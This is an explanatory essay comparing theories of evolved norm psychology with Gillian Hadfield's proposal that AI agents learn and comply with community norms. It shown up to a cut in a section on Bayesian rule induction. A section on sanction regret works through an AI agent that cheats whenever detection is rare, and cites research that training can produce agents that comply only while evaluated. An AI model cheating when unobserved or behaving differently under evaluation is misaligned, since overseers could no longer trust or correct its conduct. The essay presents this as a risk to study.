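# Evolved norm psychology as a model for normatively competent AI

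## What is norm psychology, and did it evolve as Chudek and Henrich say?

Norm psychology is the set of mental mechanisms and motives with which people learn, follow and enforce their community's norms. A norm is a learned standard of behaviour that a community shares and enforces. Some norms deal with killing, theft or sharing food, and others with how close to stand to a stranger or who may wear which hat. Every known society has norms, but their content varies enormously. People enforce them with sanctions, meaning any response that leaves someone worse off for their behaviour, from a sharp word to exclusion from the group.

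The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich coined the term "norm psychology" in 2006. In 2011, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich published an influential evolutionary account of it, *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*. They hold that norm psychology is a genetic adaptation that arose through culture-gene coevolution, in which learned culture changes which genes natural selection favours, and those genes in turn change how people learn culture. On this view, a newborn knows none of the local rules but is equipped to look for them. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues have since argued that AI agents need a comparable ability, so it matters whether people inherit a specialised ability or develop it through ordinary learning in a world full of rules.

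### Why it pays to copy the neighbours

*The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021), a later statement of the same programme, starts the argument with survival, using the example of European explorers who got lost in Australia, Panama or the Arctic. Despite their large brains, the explorers did not know how to live as foragers, because hardly anyone works out alone how to detoxify a plant or start a fire. Such know-how builds up over generations until it exceeds anything one person could invent.

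Chudek and Henrich place the start of this build-up within the last two million years. From then on, brains that were good at learning from others had an advantage, and selection favoured rules of thumb about whom to copy: the skilled, the successful, people others defer to, and the majority. Better learners could carry more culture, which made the ability to learn even more useful.

People who copy the same models come to resemble one another, and they then benefit from fitting in. A group may return to the same camp each season or use one gesture for a viper, and a member who uses a different gesture can't warn the others. This creates a second pressure, to notice what most people in the group do, to do the same, and perhaps to come to want it for its own sake. Chudek and Henrich think much of the machinery for spotting norms, and departures from them, already existed at this stage, before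 any punishment.

### Why punishment can prop up any rule

People conform without enforcement when each of them gains by it, but each member of a group can gain by not helping to dig a shared well. Suppose that in a group of ten, each member's digging takes effort worth 1 unit of water and produces 3 units, split equally, so that the digger gets back 0.3. If all ten dig, each ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. If nobody digs, each has 0. But whatever the other nine do, a member who stays at home saves 1 and forgoes only 0.3, a gain of 0.7. If shirkers can expect a sanction worth 2, staying at home brings a loss of 1.3 instead, so everyone digs.

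Suppose the same group also requires everyone to wear a hat that does nobody any good and leaves each wearer 1 worse off. Someone who goes bareheaded saves 1 but loses 2 to the sanction, ending up 1 worse off than those who comply, so everyone wears the hat. The usefulness of the well played no part in keeping people at work, because diggers and shirkers both get its water. Their payoffs differ only by the effort of digging and the sanction.

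Chudek and Henrich conclude that any mechanism that can sustain cooperation that demands personal sacrifice can sustain any other behaviour that demands as much, including behaviour that harms the whole group. Their examples include deforming infants' skulls and eating dead relatives, which spreads disease. They count this in the theory's favour, because explanations of cooperation based on kinship or trading favours require someone to benefit, and so explain little about food taboos or prescribed clothing. In Hadfield's later theory, even pointless rules serve a function.

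Another difficulty with the models is that enforced rules are stable once common but cannot spread while rare, because a lone punisher in a group of ten bears the whole burden of enforcement and changes nothing. Either chance or a prestigious leader in a small founding group has to get a rule started.

### Who pays to punish?

Punishing takes effort and risks revenge. Suppose it lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5. A member who digs and wears the hat but leaves the punishing to others still benefits from the well and avoids that loss. Theorists call such people second-order free riders. If they become more common, the expected sanction shrinks. Members stop wearing the hat once it falls below 1, and stop digging once it falls below 0.7.

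Chudek and Henrich review several explanations of how punishment can persist. In one, people who skip the common work get a bad reputation, and others may then refuse to help them in later one-to-one dealings. Refusing saves effort, so the punisher benefits. Another is a punishment pool, such as a police force, which sustains itself by punishing those who do not contribute to it. Punishing can also advertise qualities that are hard to see, and so win the punisher allies or mates. Or people can signal beforehand, at some loss to themselves, that they intend to punish. In the version that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, they punish only if enough others have signalled too.

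The least obvious answer relies on conformist learning, the tendency to copy the majority when the alternatives have similar payoffs. This tendency is too weak to keep people digging or punishing shirkers. But where nearly everyone punishes shirkers, there is almost never a non-punisher to punish, so being willing to punish one barely lowers a person's payoff, and weak conformity is enough to maintain that willingness. The punishment of non-punishers then sustains the punishment of shirkers, which sustains the digging.

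People can also punish norm violators out of self-interest. In a Fijian community that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, a family broke local norms by working on Sundays. While they were away, someone stole their cooking pots and crops, and someone burned one of their fields at night. Had the family been in good standing, the village would have hunted down the culprit, but instead it did nothing. Those who do such things are usually rivals with old grudges, and they keep what they steal. Because they benefit from punishing, there is no second-order problem of explaining why anyone would punish at a personal loss.

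These models show that the benefits of enforcement could have outweighed its drawbacks among early humans, but not which arrangement made this happen. Chudek and Henrich list how small-scale societies actually sustain their norms as a question for future research.

### From any rule to cooperative rules

If punishment can stabilise any norm, most groups should end up with useless rules, and large-scale cooperation should be rare. Chudek and Henrich's main candidate explanation for why useful norms spread is cultural group selection. Groups whose norms help them win wars, raise more children, attract migrants or impress their neighbours into copying them will spread those norms at the expense of other groups. Henrich and Muthukrishna add another possibility, that powerful people push the norms that suit them.

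Group selection makes many evolutionary psychologists uneasy, for good reason. Migration mixes genes between groups so thoroughly that the groups hardly differ, which leaves selection little to act on. Henrich and Muthukrishna have two replies. First, sanctions within the group already control free riding, so competition between groups only selects among rules that are already stable. Second, migration doesn't mix culture the way it mixes genes, because the children of migrants pick up local ways.

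They quantify the second reply. Competition between groups can sustain a cooperative act when R × b > c, where b is the benefit, c is the cost, R = F/(1 − F), and F is the share of all variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Handley and Mathew interviewed 759 people from four rural Kenyan populations about 49 practices and found cultural values of F between tribes of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Comparable genetic values are about 0.002. The benefit has to be nearly six times the cost when F is 0.15, and about 500 times the cost when F is 0.002.

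Handley and Mathew also gave people 16 short stories about situations such as cattle raiding and sharing water. People supported cooperating with the other party more when the two groups' norms were more similar. The theory predicts this, but contact between groups could also explain it, because people may be kinder to those they meet often and understand easily, and such contact also makes norms more alike.

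The last step in Chudek and Henrich's argument is genetic. Over many generations, people who broke their group's rules lost partners, mates or their lives, so genes that helped people identify local norms quickly and stick to them would have spread. Chudek and Henrich count shame, guilt and pride among the results, along with internalisation, which means wanting to keep a norm for its own sake. People who internalise a norm avoid harmful miscalculations about when cheating is safe. The claim that norm psychology is a genetic adaptation depends on this last step, which could be false even if all the earlier steps are true. The evidence for it has to come from how people's minds work.

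### Puppets and pointless steps

Much of that evidence comes from young children. In experiments by Hannes Rakoczy, Marco Schmidt and their colleagues, an adult does something with an object while a child watches. A puppet then handles the object differently. Three-year-olds, and in one study 18-month-olds, often protest. They move the object to where the adult had put it, or say "No!" or "Must go in there!" In some versions the child has seen the action only once, and nobody has said there is a right way to do it. Henrich and Muthukrishna conclude that children approach the social world as though rules govern it, even before they know the rules.

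A second line of work concerns over-imitation, the copying of actions that are unnecessary for the task. Children who are shown a needlessly long way to get a reward copy the unnecessary steps, even though they are able to skip them. Chimpanzees in the same situation skip them. Chudek and Henrich expected over-imitation in a species that depends on techniques passed down from others, because a learner who omits every step without an obvious purpose will eventually omit an important one, such as a step that removes poison.

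However, children copy selectively. In *Rational over-imitation*, Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers copy irrelevant actions less when doing so wastes resources. But children will sometimes copy even at a loss. Zhao (2023) showed 93 children aged four to six how to put tokens into a tube to earn stickers, with a wasteful sequence of actions along the way. The children copied the sequence faithfully when it looked like a ritual, even though they lost stickers, but otherwise skipped it and earned the maximum. So children seem to consider what kind of action they are watching, which fits the idea that they are learning conventions and counts against the idea that they simply misunderstand how the apparatus works.

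Evans (2018) cautions that most laboratory demonstrations resemble teaching, so participants may conclude that the experimenter expects them to copy the odd steps. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) also point out that infants choose the efficient means while older children copy the unnecessary steps. This pattern could reflect an inherited disposition that matures late, but learning through years of social experience would also produce it.

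### Sharing and punishing across societies

If norm psychology is universal and norms are local, children everywhere should become sensitive to norms in much the same way and then diverge in their behaviour. House and colleagues reported this pattern in 2020 after comparing prosocial choices in several societies. Adults' choices followed what other members of their own society judged to be right. Across the societies, children became responsive to new norms in middle childhood, at about the time their sharing began to differ between societies. This is among the best evidence for a shared developmental programme, but it does not show what the programme consists of.

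Punishment varies much more than the early theory suggested. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that over 70% of non-student Americans rejected an offer of 10%, while 85% of Fijian villagers accepted it. A related game tests third-party punishment, which is punishment by someone who was not the victim, by letting an onlooker pay to fine a stingy divider. Over half of American students punished the lowest offer, compared with a third of the Fijians. Players in both places thought that half was the right amount to give, and the Fijians gave fairly generously. But the Fijians thought it improper to punish, and in interviews afterwards they reported no wish to. Across 33 communities in 15 societies, willingness to punish rose with the size of the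 community.

Western players may not behave this way outside the games either. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reviews studies in which people recorded the violations they met in daily life. They seldom confronted offenders, and instead gossiped about them or avoided them. People everywhere uphold norms somehow, but it now looks doubtful that all humans have a built-in urge to pay to punish strangers.

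### Could ordinary learning do the work?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that the evidence used to support the genetic account does not support it. She agrees that norms are universal and important, appear early in life and feel binding in themselves, but argues that none of this implies a specialised genetic inheritance. Societies with similar problems and similar general-purpose minds could all have arrived at norms. Importance does not imply genes either. Reading, for example, is important, but nobody has genes for it. Early development points to genes only if children have had too little information to learn from, and they get a great deal from smiles, scoldings, games, stories and overheard remarks about the neighbours. Even the feeling that a rule is binding can be learned. For example, a Victorian child who won approval by standing whenever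 an adult came in might come to like standing itself.

Heyes's alternative has two layers. The first consists of general processes found in many animals, such as learning from reward and preferring the familiar, which produce early compliance and early enforcement. The second is explicit thought about what one ought to do. This layer is specialised for norms, but children build it from general reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through conversation and correction. Heyes calls it a cognitive gadget, a mental tool passed down through culture, like literacy. In her account, genes contribute bigger memories, more attention to faces and voices, and a stronger taste for social reward, but nothing specific to norms.

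On this account, the child who shouts at the puppet is reacting to an unpleasant surprise, not defending a rule, and has learned that saying "No!" and "must" makes others change course. Heyes adds that if the children were announcing a norm, they would be doing so on very weak evidence, having seen one person do one thing once. A defender of Chudek and Henrich can answer that jumping to conclusions carries little risk when most of what adults do in front of children follows some convention.

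Heyes also cites studies showing that people infer that what is common is right. For example, children aged 4 to 13 who are told that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who listens to another. She thinks mere frequency should not affect a mechanism dedicated to rules in this way. The objection is stronger against Sripada and Stich's model, which has a separate store of rules, than against Chudek and Henrich's, where selection favours people who adopt whatever the majority does in the second step. Heyes anticipates the appeal to a majority bias and replies that this bias affects all social learning, so relying on it gives up some of the claim to a special mechanism.

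Heyes's opponents reasonably ask why, if thinking about norms mattered so much for so long, it did not come to depend more on genes and less on culture. Biologists call this process genetic assimilation, in which selection favours variants that need less and less experience to develop the same trait. Heyes replies that cultural transmission may have been reliable enough to leave genes little to improve. She also discusses fear of snakes, which is often cited as an example of specialised learning. Snakes grab attention more readily than flowers, but on her reading of fifty years of research, people learn about both by the same computations and lose both fears at the same rate. Evolution changed the input to learning but not the learning process. Thinking about norms may have evolved differently.

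The philosophers Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that norm psychology is a single thing. They define a normative regularity as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains by social pressure, and they ask what sustains each one. People may learn a norm from a sign in the park, from a companion's visible displeasure, or from being jostled on an escalator. Most skiers stay within bounds because the runs lead to the lift and the car park, and many need never think about the rule. The definition is broad enough to include Mormon crickets, which march in step because a cricket that stops gets eaten from behind, and Westra and Andrews accept this.

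They allow that Chudek and Henrich might be weak pluralists, who hold that many mechanisms evolved piecemeal and now work together for one purpose. Their own strong pluralism denies that the mechanisms share a purpose or work together. It makes few general predictions, as they admit, so it is hard to refute.

### Which findings tell the views apart?

Most of the findings, including universality, early protest, over-imitation, the Kenyan figures and the models of punishment, are compatible with a specialised adaptation, a cultural gadget or a mixture of mechanisms. Henrich and Muthukrishna themselves think the punishment models most plausibly describe cultural processes. The contrast with chimpanzees shows that human genes matter somewhere, which Heyes accepts. Brain studies in which agreement with a group activates the same reward circuits as food or money fit her view, but a specialised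 system could use those circuits too. Some of her own evidence doesn't distinguish between the views either. Children whose parents use more words like "must" and "should" also use more of them, but those children share their parents' genes as well.

A more telling test is whether following a norm and enforcing it rise and fall together, as they should if one integrated system stores the norm and drives both. Heyes cites experiments in which exposure to institutions that punish stinginess made people give more but did not make them readier to punish others for being stingy. The Fijian villagers likewise shared the norm of giving half but did not punish those who broke it. Both results count against a fixed link between obeying and punishing, but they are compatible with a looser inherited readiness to learn norms, with local culture determining who may enforce them and how.

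Heyes proposes direct tests. In one, experimenters would reward children for copying people they normally ignore, such as younger children, outsiders or a careless adult. Children should learn this easily if copying rests on general learning, but resist if it rests on a specialised drive. In others, experimenters would make the puppet's "wrong" action as familiar as the adult's, or reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. On Heyes's account, children should then protest less, or even protest when the puppet performs the "right" action. On the rival account, these manipulations should make little difference. Nobody had run these experiments when Heyes proposed them.

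## What does Hadfield's normatively competent AI take from the human case?

Hadfield's proposal for AI relies on the idea that enforcement can hold almost any rule in place. It leaves open whether people inherit their readiness to learn and enforce rules or acquire it as they grow up, so it does not depend on how those experiments would turn out. The fullest statement of the proposal is *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026). It deals with AI agents, which take a general instruction, make a plan and act on it with little supervision, for example by running an online shop. Hadfield and her colleagues argue that such agents need normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust future actions.

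### Why not write the values down?

Two common ways of aligning AI models start from what people say they value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Hadfield and her co-authors think both are worth pursuing, but object that both treat values as something a developer can collect and store. In their view, a community's values result from what its members do, tolerate and object to, and they change over time. Communities that once let businesses turn customers away because of their race now forbid it. Smaller norms can change much faster. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, cites experiments in which norms emerge and shift within a single episode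 of repeated interaction.

The other half of the objection comes from the economics of contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2019 that an AI designer is like someone drafting a contract. As *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) summarises their argument, both have to translate a goal into terms that can guide someone else's behaviour, and part of the goal is lost in the process. Nobody can foresee every situation or work out the best response to each. Any objective a designer writes will therefore leave something out, and an agent that pursues it single-mindedly may take resources away from whatever is missing.

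When a contract has gaps, people rely on the surrounding norms and laws. But these have gaps too, because rules must be general to be useful. For example, a retailer might instruct an agent to choose suppliers based on price, quality and reliability. A local official then urges the agent to drop one supplier, perhaps because the supplier opposed the official's re-election, used unfair labour practices or insulted a wealthy resident. The instructions cover none of these reasons. Communities might also disagree about which of them is a good reason, so a longer list of instructions would not settle whether to drop the supplier.

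Developers have been moving towards the same conclusion. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI revised it in October 2026, the company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance and added a default of following relevant social norms, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its models, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), says that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and that judgment can adapt to new ones.

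The change has limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. OpenAI keeps models under a chain of command because, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, training them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean adjudicating morality on a very broad scale.

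So Wynn and colleagues are no longer quite fair in describing developers as aiming at a fixed target. OpenAI and Hadfield both accept that the written text can't cover every case, but they differ on what should guide the model when it doesn't. OpenAI asks the model to work out what its users and developers intend, using the conversation, memories and other context. Hadfield wants it to work out what the surrounding community would punish. A user's intentions are often a poor guide to that, as in the example of the retailer's agent.

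### Labels first, then punishment

Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published the theory behind this in 2012 and developed it further in 2014. While most theories of norms focus on why people comply, Hadfield and Weingast ask why ordinary people would bother to punish, and how they come to punish the same things. If a group solves both problems, compliance follows, because people avoid what others reliably punish.

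The second problem is getting people to agree on which acts to punish. Suppose a merchant gains 3 by cheating and loses 0.5 for each customer who then stays away. Of ten customers, five would leave over short weight and the other five over watered wine. Either trick loses the merchant 2.5, so either is still profitable. If all ten agree that both tricks are grounds for leaving, either one loses the merchant 5, and the cheating stops even though the customers are no angrier than before.

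That agreement comes from a classification institution, which is whatever a group accepts as deciding which behaviour is punishable. In small foraging bands it may be just talk and mockery. As groups grow and their members' lives diverge, talk leaves more cases unclear or disputed, and people start to want an identifiable body, such as a court, to settle them. Hadfield and Weingast show that people will coordinate their punishment on such a body's rulings only if it has certain "legal attributes", including stability, clarity, generality and neutrality. Legal philosophers usually praise these features as part of the rule of law, but here they matter because customers who can't predict a ruling can't coordinate a boycott on it.

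When members share the labels and punish accordingly, the group has a normative social order, a stable state in which people sanction the same behaviours and therefore mostly avoid them. An institution with the legal attributes can then change a label without destabilising the rest of the order. But its power is limited. Hadfield and her co-authors cite research she did with Sarah Mathew and others among the Turkana, herders in Kenya whose elders can rule on new situations but have little or no power to change long-standing norms.

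The essay lists three possible reasons why people punish. They may have an innate taste for it. Punishing may itself be a norm, which others enforce. Or, as Hadfield and Weingast suggest, people may punish to signal that they still support the order and so keep it from collapsing. The model works if any one of these is true, and the last two require only rational self-interest.

### What pointless rules are good for

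A silly rule is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the idea with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, use only dark ones and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system that learned arrow-making from the Awá but kept only the useful steps, as the chimpanzees did in the over-imitation experiments, would make good arrows but break the Awá's rules for making them.

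Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules carry information. Someone deciding whether to stay in a group wants to know whether the others would still act against a thief. If thefts are rare, they have few chances to find out. But they can see every day what hats and feathers people wear and how the group reacts to the wrong ones.

They tested this in a simulation with groups of 100 members. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members are punishers, who give up a small part of their payoff to signal that they will punish any violation. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise, but a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Members know the rules but not how many punishers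 there are, which they learn about from what they see. They can leave permanently for a payoff of 0. Ignoring what punishers give up to signal, staying is better than leaving only if more than half the members are punishers.

The experimenters varied the share of silly rules, the signalling cost, the share of punishers and the members' initial beliefs. Silly interactions were added to the important ones, so when 90% of the rules were silly, members had ten interactions in the time they would otherwise have had one.

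They began with groups in which 60% of members were punishers and every member was confident of this, as if they had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules only harmed these groups, because signaling taught members nothing new and still lowered their payoffs. When signaling lowered payoffs more, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.

Next, the experimenters made members less certain of the share of punishers without changing the number of punishers. Members still put the share at 60%, but as if they had met only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers a confident member's estimate from 0.6 to 30/51, or about 0.59, but it lowers an uncertain member's estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4, which is below the break-even point. A few unlucky encounters can therefore drive members out of a group worth staying in. Silly rules let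 members gather more evidence before they have much at stake. With a low signalling cost, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules survived 250 rounds of important interactions, with an average of 50 members. Where silly rules were scarcer, the surviving groups lost most of their members before they stabilised.

In the last test, the share of punishers actually fell, to 40%, which left members better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden collapsed sooner than groups with fewer. This counts as success in the simulation, because members stopped investing in an order that no longer protected them.

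The result depends heavily on the assumption that each punisher in the simulation punishes every kind of violation, which makes a reaction to a hat as informative as a reaction to a theft. If the people who object to hats aren't the ones who would stop a thief, watching them reveals much less. The simulation also starts with the silly rules already in place, so it gives a reason they might last but doesn't explain how they begin.

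Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw two lessons for AI. First, important rules should differ between communities only for a reason, whereas silly rules can differ arbitrarily, so a system that doesn't distinguish them will make bad predictions in an unfamiliar place. Second, when a system can't comply with every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. A system that only counts how often people enforce each rule would reduce its compliance with all of them equally.

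### How much comes from norm psychology?

Hadfield's account closely resembles Chudek and Henrich's, but the 2018 silly-rules paper, the 2026 essay and *Reading the Room* do not cite their 2011 article. The links are indirect, through earlier and related work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper on how punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else", in the words of its title, and take the idea of signalling punishment in advance from Boyd, Gintis and Bowles. The Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell essay cites Henrich and Boyd's 2001 model, in which weak conformity keeps punishment going. It also cites a 2019 paper by Bhui, Chudek and Henrich when discussing communities that let victims retaliate only against behaviour the group has classed as wrong.

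Hadfield's programme shares Chudek and Henrich's models of punishment, and therefore their conclusion that enforcement can support arbitrary norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a group with a few undemanding rules about hats may outlast a group with no such rules.

The bigger difference is that Hadfield's model leaves out the genetic step. It must do so to cover machines, and the essay recommends the model because it assumes nothing uniquely human about the agents. The essay claims only that any lasting arrangement must roughly serve the individuals in it, not that people really are rational maximisers. Heyes's criticism therefore does not apply to the model, since it concerns what evolution built into human minds. But omitting the genetic step also means omitting internalisation, so a rational maximiser lacks the protection against misjudged cheating that Chudek and Henrich ascribe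 to people.

### An agent can be competent and still cheat

Hadfield and her co-authors recognise this and define two separate properties. The first is competence. An agent enters a community without knowing how it classifies actions or how its members respond to violations. It starts with some beliefs about these things and updates them from experience. Let V be the total payoff an agent can expect, with sanctions counted as losses. The agent is normatively competent to within ε if

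V(an agent that already knows the norms) − V(this agent) ≤ ε

across the range of communities it might enter. A small ε means that not knowing the norms at the start cost the agent little. There is a limit to how small it can get. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it and suffer the sanction, every newcomer will sometimes do worse than an insider.

The second property, normative compliance, means keeping to a community's classifications even where a violation would go unpunished. Its measure is sanction regret:

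sanction regret = punishable acts by this agent − punishable acts under the community's equilibrium behaviour

Later acts count for less. An act counts whether or not anyone notices it.

Suppose a violation gains an agent 1, the fine is 10, and the community detects 5% of violations. The expected fine is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so each violation brings an average profit of 0.5. An agent that knows these odds and cares only about its payoff will break the rule every time. Over 100 opportunities it gains 100, pays about five fines and ends up about 50 ahead. Its sanction regret is 100 if nobody else breaks the rule and later acts count in full. A compliant agent has a regret of zero, but the first definition, read literally, makes it the less competent agent, because a fully informed maximiser would have earned about 50 more.

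If everyone in a community faced these odds, everyone would profit by cheating and the order would not be stable. The odds make more sense for a newcomer whom the existing enforcement doesn't fit. If the community catches one human violation in five, people expect to lose 2 for a gain of 1, so they comply. An AI agent that works faster or leaves fewer traces might instead face the 5% chance of being caught. Hadfield and her co-authors argue for requiring compliance as well as competence partly because AI systems may behave in unexpected ways that defeat existing enforcement.

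They offer Adam Smith's impartial spectator, the imagined fair-minded observer whom a moral person consults, as a model of compliance. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would find out. Sanction regret measures how closely an agent approximates this, but it is not a method for producing such an agent. *Norms at a Price* (2026) gives a reason to expect that producing one will be difficult. Training that scores an agent's behaviour tends to select for compliance under evaluation, which can look the same as real compliance. The paper recommends building agents that lack the option of breaking the most important prohibitions, and using dispositions and oversight for the vaguer norms. That may well be sensible, but it brings back a fixed list for the rules that matter most.

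### What if the community's norms are bad?

An agent that learns whatever its community enforces will learn segregation in a segregated town. The Hadfield and Weingast model does not prevent this, because it explains what makes an order stable and applies equally well to a stable caste system.

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) raises the related problem of outdated norms. A robot trained on children's stories from twenty years ago may perpetuate ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. Normative competence should help with this, since a competent agent would notice that people no longer object when an outdated norm is broken, but it does not help with a harmful norm that people still strongly enforce.

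Hadfield and her co-authors answer by appealing to democracy. In a democratic order, the main classification institution reflects the equal worth of all members, who ultimately control it. They can contest a norm in public, change the law or the government, and expect enforcement to follow. Higher institutions also restrain lower ones. In the United States, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children, and a competent agent would have to understand both the group's norms and the legal limits on them. Such an agent would also need to distinguish a malfunction from a breach meant to contest a norm. But Hadfield and her co-authors don't want AI agents to press their own political views. They suspect that trying to build agents that are better democrats than people is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would displace the human process of deciding.

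This division of labour is reasonable in a working democracy, but the reply offers little under a dictatorship. Even in a democracy, reform can take decades, and meanwhile an agent with low sanction regret goes along with the old rule. A shopkeeper who openly served everyone in a segregated town would have had a higher sanction regret than one who turned black customers away. Compliance in this sense can't be all that people want from an AI agent. Firm written limits, such as those OpenAI keeps in its Spec alongside the appeal to judgment, could rule out some conduct regardless of what the community enforces. Somebody would then have to choose the limits, and Hadfield's complaint about developers' methods is partly about who chooses.

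### Following norms without calculating

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, entirely reject the view of people as rational maximisers. They model a person as something like a large language model, trained on a culture and continuing its patterns. On their account, people ask what a person like them does in a situation like this, rather than weighing payoffs. They class Hadfield and Weingast's 2012 model among the rational-choice theories they oppose, but borrow from the 2014 version the idea that sanctioning sorts behaviour into appropriate and inappropriate. They cite Chudek and Henrich's 2011 article, which the three Hadfield papers do not.

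In Leibo and colleagues' theory, a sanction works mainly as information. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about what prime ministers may do, even though the prime minister never hears of it and so isn't punished. In the earlier example, raising the fine from 10 to 30 makes the expected fine 1.5, and the payoff-maximising agent stops cheating at once. An agent that fits the theory might have been honest at either fine if the traders it had learned from were honest, or kept cheating after the increase if they cheated.

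Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives work, which makes the contrast less sharp. They think people can learn to calculate where their culture considers it appropriate. Their theory can therefore accommodate most of what a rational-choice theory predicts, and they argue that it is preferable because it is simpler. It is simpler in one respect, since nobody has to specify in advance what people want. But it models each person as starting with a trained language model, and so assumes much of the culture whose origins Chudek and Henrich set out to explain.

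## Can AI agents learn and enforce a group's norms?

Whether an agent weighs sanctions or continues the patterns of a culture, it first has to learn the local rules. Researchers have mostly tested this in small artificial communities with invented rules, so that an agent can't succeed by recalling its training. In the hardest of these tests, published in November 2026, the best language model both finished its task and obeyed the hidden rule about 55% of the time. Evidence on enforcement comes mainly from older and much simpler agents.

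### Punishing along with the group

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts out acting at random and gradually does more of whatever earns it reward. In one of the games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group eats best if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, the other half get twice as much from green, and every agent does better by eating than by planting. Agents take on the colour of the berries they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so others can often see who is shirking. They can also zap one another with a beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and another soon afterwards removes it for 25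 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The classifier learns from a public record of every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. An agent earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for zapping when its classifier doesn't. The design doesn't determine which behaviour is wrong. If a few agents happen to zap green planters early on, the classifiers learn the pattern, the bonus leads other agents to zap green planters too, and planting green is no longer worthwhile.

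Groups with classifiers earned more and were more likely to settle on one colour. Groups with and without classifiers zapped about equally often, so the improvement came from whom they zapped. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. We would expect this from Chudek and Henrich's argument, since punishment can sustain a bad rule as easily as a good one. However, the designers gave the agents a reason to punish, through the bonus, rather than leaving them to discover one. The bonus stands in for an innate taste for punishing.

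The designers also had to freeze the classifiers partway through. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings in the other game, which involves cleaning up pollution, rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why. One possibility is that when everyone obeys, the record no longer contains violations, and the classifiers lose the ability to recognize them.

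In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested silly rules in a similar world. Some berries there are poisonous, but the poison acts late, so agents have trouble connecting the harm with the berry. If eating the berry is taboo, punishment follows at once and agents learn more easily to avoid it. Adding a silly rule, a taboo on a harmless berry, raised the group's earnings further. In a 2020 version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, the advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning.

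In the 2018 simulation, silly rules helped by showing members how many punishers were around them, whereas here they help by giving agents more practice at punishing and avoiding punishment. But as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, the designers wrote the classification of taboos by hand. The agents learned to enforce and obey it without having to work out what it was.

### Treating restraint as evidence

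Agents of this kind need millions of steps of practice, which no newcomer to a real community gets. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) reduced this to a few hundred in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their learner starts with 68 candidate norms and assumes that everyone else follows the same ones. It can estimate what a purely selfish agent would do, so when someone passes up an obvious gain, the learner raises the probability of any norm that would explain the choice.

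Suppose the learner gives a ban on taking apples from other people's land a 10% chance of being real. It expects an agent without such a rule to walk past the apples 20% of the time, and an agent with the rule to do so 95% of the time. After one agent walks past, the learner raises the chance to about 35%, after a second to 71%, and after a third to 92%.

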